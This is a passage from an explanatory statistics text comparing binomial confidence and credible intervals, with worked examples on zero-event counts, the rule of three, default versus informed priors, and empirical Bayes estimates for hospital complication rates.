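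All these intervals assume that the questions are independent and equally likely to be answered correctly. If several questions concern the same passage of text, a model may get them all wrong because of one misreading. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such groups of questions and found that only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. In the main simulations, the data again came from the Bayesian model's own prior. The appendix varies the overall accuracy, but even its runs with fixed accuracies draw the amount of variation between groups from that prior. The result shows that ignoring the groups is a mistake, but is weaker evidence that this particular model would work on real benchmarks.

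### Average or minimum coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether "95%" should describe an interval's average coverage or its minimum. In a comment on Brown and colleagues, George Casella takes the traditional view that it should be the minimum: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also prefer too much coverage to too little.

Corcoran and Mehta also argue that guaranteeing coverage adds little to an interval's length. A computer can search for exact intervals shorter than Clopper-Pearson, and with 25 trials the ones they tested were at most 0.025 longer on average than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and his co-authors reply that this difference can be 8% of the length, which they don't consider negligible. Thulin adds that the shortest exact intervals can be odd, since for some data the 90% interval isn't contained in the 95% interval.

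Brown and colleagues argue mainly that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee based on a model is approximate too. Thulin points out that counts are an unusual case, because researchers can often be confident that the binomial model holds. That confidence is reasonable for a random sample of voters, but less so for benchmark questions that share a passage.

Cousins and colleagues object to averaging over p because the true p is fixed, so an average over many values doesn't describe repeated samples from any one of them. They average over data instead. In particle physics, the total number of events often varies randomly between runs of an experiment, which smooths out many of the jumps in coverage while p stays fixed. Mid-p intervals do very well by this standard. But the method doesn't help a pollster who decides in advance to interview 1,000 people. For strict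 coverage at a fixed number of trials, Cousins and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson if the interval has to be central.

Their objection raises a problem for frequentists who prefer average coverage, because averaging over p requires weights, and the weights act as a prior. The uniform-prior interval does well under equal weights, but with 10 trials its coverage would be about 91% for a researcher who studies only events with probabilities near 0.05. Average coverage is a sensible standard for someone who will report many proportions spread across the whole range. It is less useful to a regulator who must decide about a single device, and Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

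People can also adjust an exact interval to target average coverage, or a credible interval to target minimum coverage. In another comment on Brown and his co-authors, Thomas Santner lowered the stated level of an exact method to 93.5% for 50 trials, which brought its average coverage to about 95%. Thulin considered raising the level of the Jeffreys interval until its minimum coverage reached 95%, which took a level of about 96% with 1,000 to 1,500 trials. At that level, the Jeffreys interval would need 186 more observations than the Clopper-Pearson interval to have an expected length of 0.04 at p = 0.5. However, both would need about 2,500 trials, which is above the range for which Thulin gives the adjustment. Someone who needs guaranteed minimum coverage is therefore probably better off with the exact interval than with a widened credible one.

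## Zero counts, rare events and when to use an informed prior

With 7 successes in 10 trials, the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors give similar answers. Their answers differ much more when the event of interest has never happened, such as when none of a surgeon's patients have died or a new device has not yet failed. In these examples, a death or failure counts as a "success".

### No events in 20 trials

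Suppose 20 patients have an operation and none has a complication. The table gives estimates and one-sided 95% upper limits for the complication rate p.

| Method | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample proportion, with the exact limit | 0 | 0.139 |
| Uniform prior | 1/22 = 0.045 | 0.133 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/21 = 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Haldane prior | no proper posterior | none |

When no events have been observed, the posterior mean under the uniform prior is almost twice the mean under the Jeffreys prior. Under the Haldane prior, the posterior mean is undefined because the posterior is improper until the event has happened at least once.

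A sample proportion of 0 is a poor guide to whether the event can happen. If p were 0.05, 36% of samples of 20 would contain no events. Even long runs can contain none. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) shows that this happens in about 0.7% of samples of 1,000 trials when p = 0.005. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons who report series of operations with no deaths.

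### The rule of three

The exact upper limit u is the value of p at which a sample with no events would have a probability of only 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small medical studies. The probability of no events in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ, so

(1−u)ⁿ = 0.05 and u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When no events occur in n trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for the proportion is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.139 for n = 20. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density is (n+1)(1−p)ⁿ, and the area above u is (1−u)^(n+1). Setting that area to 5% gives an upper limit of u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or 0.133 for n = 20. The uniform-prior limit therefore equals the exact limit for n + 1 trials with no events.

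Taking logarithms of (1−u)^n = 0.05 gives n log(1−u) = −2.996. When u is small, log(1−u) is close to −u, so the upper limit u is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 0.150 for 20 trials, which is slightly too high, and 0.0030 for 1,000 trials, which is almost exact.

Any prior whose density is finite and positive at zero leads to the 3/n rule, because after many event-free trials the posterior is concentrated so close to zero that the prior is nearly constant there. The Jeffreys prior instead gives an upper limit of about 1.92/n in large samples, because its density goes to infinity as p approaches 0. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common default priors only the uniform prior and one by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule.

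Tuyl and his co-authors also point out that the rule limits p, but people sometimes misuse it to conclude that if n trials produced no events, the next n will produce at most three, with 95% confidence. That limit is too low because the number of future events also varies by chance. Under the uniform prior and for large n, the next n trials contain no events with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability of three or fewer events is therefore 93.75%, and the limit must be raised to four to exceed 95%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

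Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale. This treats an upper limit as an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make the side effects look more common than they are. For example, if none of 3,000 trial patients had a certain reaction, the rule gives it a frequency of 1 in 1,000, while a reaction that one of those patients did have would get its observed frequency of 1 in 3,000.

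### Uniform or Jeffreys after zero events

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, argue for the uniform prior when there are no events. They object to priors with pseudo-counts below 1, which concentrate probability near 0 and 1 and can outweigh the data there. In the example of 20 patients, the posterior probability that the complication rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 16% under the Jeffreys prior and 2% under the uniform prior. The data don't justify the higher figure, because 20 event-free operations are almost as likely at a rate of 1 in 200 (90%) as at 1 in 1,000 (98%).

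The uniform prior also gives a safer upper limit. If p is just above 0.090, the Jeffreys limit is too low whenever there are no events, which happens in 15% of samples. If p is just above 0.133, the uniform-prior limit is too low in at most 6% of samples. This is a good reason to prefer the uniform prior when reporting how high a risk might be.

The case for the Jeffreys prior is strongest when small rates are plausible beforehand. It gives values of p below 0.01 a probability of 6%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, and it is more accurate if p is that small. With 20 trials and p = 0.01, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.032 for the Jeffreys mean and 0.049 for the uniform-prior mean. The coverage of the Jeffreys one-sided limits jumps between nearby values of p, but its average over those values is about right.

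Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, find no compelling reason to prefer the uniform or the Jeffreys prior when every trial has the same outcome. They propose an estimate that doesn't use a prior. They measure how compatible each value of p is with the data, then choose the estimate that minimizes the largest expected squared error over all distributions for p consistent with those measurements. For 20 trials with the same outcome, their estimate lies between the posterior means under the two priors. It still depends on convention, because minimizing squared error in the log-odds instead of p would generally give a different result.

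### When the true rate is tiny

Neither default prior, uniform or Jeffreys, works well for very rare events. Suppose a component fails once in a million uses, and 1,000 tests produce no failures, as they will 99.9% of the time. The posterior mean under the uniform prior is 1/1,002, about 1,000 times the true rate. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is about 500 times the true rate. Even after a million tests, the posterior mean under the uniform prior would average about twice the true rate.

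The upper limit of 0.003 is still correct, because the true rate is below it. The posterior mean fails because the data only rule out high rates, and the prior determines how the remaining probability divides among the low ones. The uniform prior makes a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a hundred times as probable as one between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

J. B. S. Haldane proposed his prior with such problems in mind. According to Agresti and Hitchcock's *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis*, he suggested that a mutation rate might be about as likely to lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of p has this property, and a lower cut-off makes it proper. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, 1,000 failure-free tests give a posterior median of 2.4 in a million, close to the true rate. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, the median falls to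 0.24 in a million. An engineer therefore needs some knowledge from outside the tests of how small the rate could be.

### Forty or 75 successes in 75 trials

The prior can matter even when the sample is large. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Generally Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, compare 40 successes in 75 trials with 75 successes in 75 trials. Almost any reasonable prior will do with 40 successes, but the choice needs care with 75, because the posterior mean then depends more on the prior.

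| Prior | Success rate after 40 of 75 | Failure rate after 75 of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.532 | 0.0130 |
| Jeffreys | 0.533 | 0.0066 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.533 | 0.0001 |

With 40 successes in 75 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys posterior means differ by less than 1% of the posterior standard deviation. With 75 successes in 75 trials, they differ by about half a standard deviation, and the estimated failure rates differ by a factor of two. That difference matters little for judging whether the procedure usually works, but a lot for budgeting for failures.

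Gelman and his co-authors recommend considering, before seeing the data, what data could occur and whether the prior would give sensible answers for all of them. For example, someone planning 75 trials can check what they would report if all 75 succeeded.

### Forecasts and the length of a trial

Forecasters often use the rule of succession to estimate the chance of a war, pandemic or earthquake. But these events happen in continuous time, so the forecaster has to choose how long a trial lasts. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the forecast depends on this choice.

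Suppose a year has passed without an event. If each trial is a year, the rule of succession gives a 1/3 chance of an event next year. If each trial is a month, there have been 12 event-free trials, and the chance that the next 12 are also event-free is

13/14 × 14/15 × ... × 24/25 = 13/25

The chance of an event is then 48%. If a year is divided into N periods, the chance that the next year is event-free is (N+1)/(2N+1), so the chance of an event approaches 50% as the periods get shorter.

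The forecasts differ because they start from different priors. A uniform prior on the yearly chance gives an event-free year a prior probability of 1/2, whereas a uniform prior on the monthly chance gives it 1/13. The forecast from the Jeffreys prior still depends on the time unit, but less so, with a 25% chance of an event when counting in years and 29% in months.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the success probability with a rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time, and assume that events occur independently at this constant rate. They look for a prior that doesn't change when the unit of time does, and arrive at a density proportional to 1/λ. After S events in a period T, the chance of no events in a further period t is then

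(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With no events this equals 1, which would make a future event impossible. They therefore add an imaginary event and recommend

(1 + t/T)^(−(S+1))

for an observation period fixed in advance. After one event-free year, the chance of an event in the next year is 50%, whatever the unit of time. If the record starts with the first known event, that event says nothing about the rate, so they leave it out of the count.

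The formula removes the dependence on the unit, but its forecasts still depend on the choice of prior. Any prior proportional to a power of λ gives forecasts that don't depend on the unit, because changing the unit only multiplies this improper prior by a constant, which cancels. The recommended formula corresponds to a flat prior on λ, which gives a 50% chance of an event in the next year after one event-free year. The Jeffreys prior for a rate, proportional to 1/√λ, gives 29%.

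Sevilla and Erdil's example of strong earthquakes in Chile shows the difference. Using the three most recent ones as of 2022, they calculated a 62% chance of another before 2030 from the 1/λ prior. Adding the imaginary event raises this to 77%, almost the same as the 76% they got from the rule of succession with monthly trials. The prior matters less with the 14 earthquakes since 1906, which give 56% without the imaginary event and 58% with it.

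Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is also unsuitable when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period. After one event-free day, it gives a 99.7% chance of an event within the next year. For such cases, they suggest using information from comparable events. If similar events happen in about 1 year in 100, for example, a forecaster could start from Beta(1, 99) for the yearly chance. After one event-free year, the chance of an event in the next year would be 1/101, compared with 1/3 under the uniform prior.

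### Giving "never" and "always" a probability

As the raven example showed, the uniform prior gives zero probability to a universal law in an infinite population, however many results agree with it. Zabell (1989) writes that philosophers saw a version of this result as a serious setback for Laplace's attempt to justify induction with probability. One remedy is to give the law itself a prior probability above zero.

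Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the first specific proposal to a 1932 paper by Haldane. With half the prior probability on p = 1 and the other half spread uniformly, the chance that the next trial fails after n successes is 1/(n+2)², compared with 1/(n+2) under the uniform prior. The difference is larger for long forecasts. After 10 successes, the chance that the next 11 trials all succeed is 96% under the mixed prior, compared with 50% under the uniform prior.

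Jeffreys put the same probability k on each extreme, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* describes. After n event-free trials, the probability that p is exactly 0 is

k(n+1) / [k(n+1) + 1 − 2k]

For the 20 patients without complications, the results are as follows.

| Prior probability of each extreme | Posterior probability that p = 0 | Estimate of p | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
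| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.133 |
| 1/100 | 0.18 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| 1/3 | 0.955 | 0.002 | 0 |

The drawback is that the answer depends heavily on k. With k = 1/3, which Jeffreys proposed in 1933 for finite populations, 20 uneventful operations are enough to make the 95% upper limit exactly zero. This choice of k would be reckless for surgery, where complications are always possible, but it is more reasonable for a question such as whether a pure compound dissolves in water, where a law without exceptions is a serious possibility.

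The extra probability changes the answer only while every trial has had the same outcome. Wagenmakers and his co-authors add that p = 1 doesn't strictly mean "always" if p is a long-run frequency, because a sequence with a few early failures followed only by successes also has a long-run frequency of 1.

### Pseudo-counts from past rates

For most rare events, people know something about the rate before the trials start. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to choose a prior mean m from past rates and a weight s, the number of trials the past information is worth. The prior is then Beta(ms, (1−m)s). If similar operations have a complication rate of 1 in 100 and this information is given the weight of 50 trials, the prior is Beta(0.5, 49.5). After 20 operations without complications, the estimate is 0.5/70 = 0.007, compared with 0.045 under the uniform prior. The weight should be smaller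 if the new operation differs a lot from the old ones.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Every symmetric default prior gives a 50% probability, before any data, that more than half of patients would react, which no doctor would believe.

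They instead set the prior mean to the old risk of 0.15% and assumed a 95% probability that the new risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. Updating it with the data from the 167 patients gives a posterior mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

This is much more plausible than an upper limit of 1.8%, but two judgments aren't enough to determine the prior. A prior of roughly Beta(0.22, 148) fits both equally well and gives a posterior mean of 0.070%, three times as high. The Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior also puts a 66% probability on a risk below one in a million, which the doctors may not have intended. Anyone who builds a prior from a mean and an upper limit should therefore check what it implies about very small values.

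Winkler and his colleagues also show that a deliberately cautious estimate can be misleading. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had recorded about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The disorder affects 1 in 250,000 babies, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The probability that she had the disorder depends strongly on the false-positive rate.

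| False-positive rate used | Rate | Probability of the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-three upper limit | 0.000231 | 1.7% |
| Uniform-prior mean | 0.000077 | 4.9% |
| Jeffreys mean | 0.000038 | 9.4% |
| Sample proportion | 0 | 100% |

Using the upper limit makes the disorder look less likely, even though it seems cautious. The posterior mean is the right input because it is the probability of a false positive on the next healthy baby. An informed Beta(1, 999) prior gives a false positive rate of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% probability of the disorder. The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer here, partly because both priors have a first pseudo-count of 1.

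Informed priors matter for more than zero counts. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls among births rarely varies by more than about a percentage point between groups. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the estimated difference falls from 8 points to 0.007 points. A sample of about 3,000 is far too small to detect a difference of a realistic size.

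### Many similar proportions

An analyst who has several similar proportions to estimate can use the data to estimate the prior too. Suppose ten hospitals each perform 20 operations, and the numbers of patients with complications are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overall rate is 12/200 = 0.06. If every hospital had this rate, the variance of the counts would be about 1.13, but the observed variance is 1.96. The hospitals therefore seem to differ by more than chance alone would explain.

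A Beta(1.5, 23.5) prior has a mean of 0.06 and predicts counts with a variance of about 1.95. Using it for every hospital gives the following estimates.

| Complications in 20 operations | Sample proportion | Separate uniform priors | Shared prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.122 |

The uniform prior raises every estimate toward one half, so the average over the ten hospitals is 0.10 instead of 0.06. The shared prior keeps the average at 0.06 and moves each hospital's estimate toward it. It lowers the estimate for the hospital with four complications from 0.200 to 0.122, because that hospital probably had some bad luck as well as a higher rate.

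Choosing the prior from the same data in this way is an empirical Bayes method. Agresti and Hitchcock explain that the traditional version chooses the prior that gives the observed data the highest probability. The variance calculation above is a shortcut. A hierarchical model instead puts a prior on the pseudo-counts and averages over their possible values. This is better when there are few groups, because data from ten hospitals can't determine the pseudo-counts precisely, and using a single fitted prior ignores that uncertainty.

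Both methods assume that nothing known in advance distinguishes the hospitals. If one hospital treats the most seriously ill patients, pulling its rate toward the others' rates would hide a real difference. The model should then include how ill the patients were.

### When a uniform prior is a reasonable default

A uniform prior is a reasonable choice if all of these conditions hold.

- There is only one proportion to estimate. If there are several similar ones, a hierarchical model will usually do better.
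- There is no relevant base rate. One test is whether a value of p above one half would surprise anyone who knows the subject, since the uniform prior gives it a probability of 50%.
- Values near 0 and 1 are possible but not especially likely. The uniform prior gives a 2% probability to values within 0.01 of either end, and none to exactly 0 or 1.
- The success probability p is the natural scale. This fails if the length of a trial is arbitrary, or if people think about the rate in powers of ten.
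- The conclusion stays the same under the Jeffreys prior.

The last condition is quick to check and depends on the decision as well as the data. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the probability that p is above one half is 89% under the uniform prior and about 90% under the Jeffreys prior, so hardly any decision would change. But a hospital might adopt an operation only if there is a 95% probability that its complication rate is below 10%. After 20 operations without complications, that probability is 89% under the uniform prior and 96% under the Jeffreys prior. The choice of default prior would decide whether the hospital adopts the operation, so the hospital should use past complication rates or collect more data.
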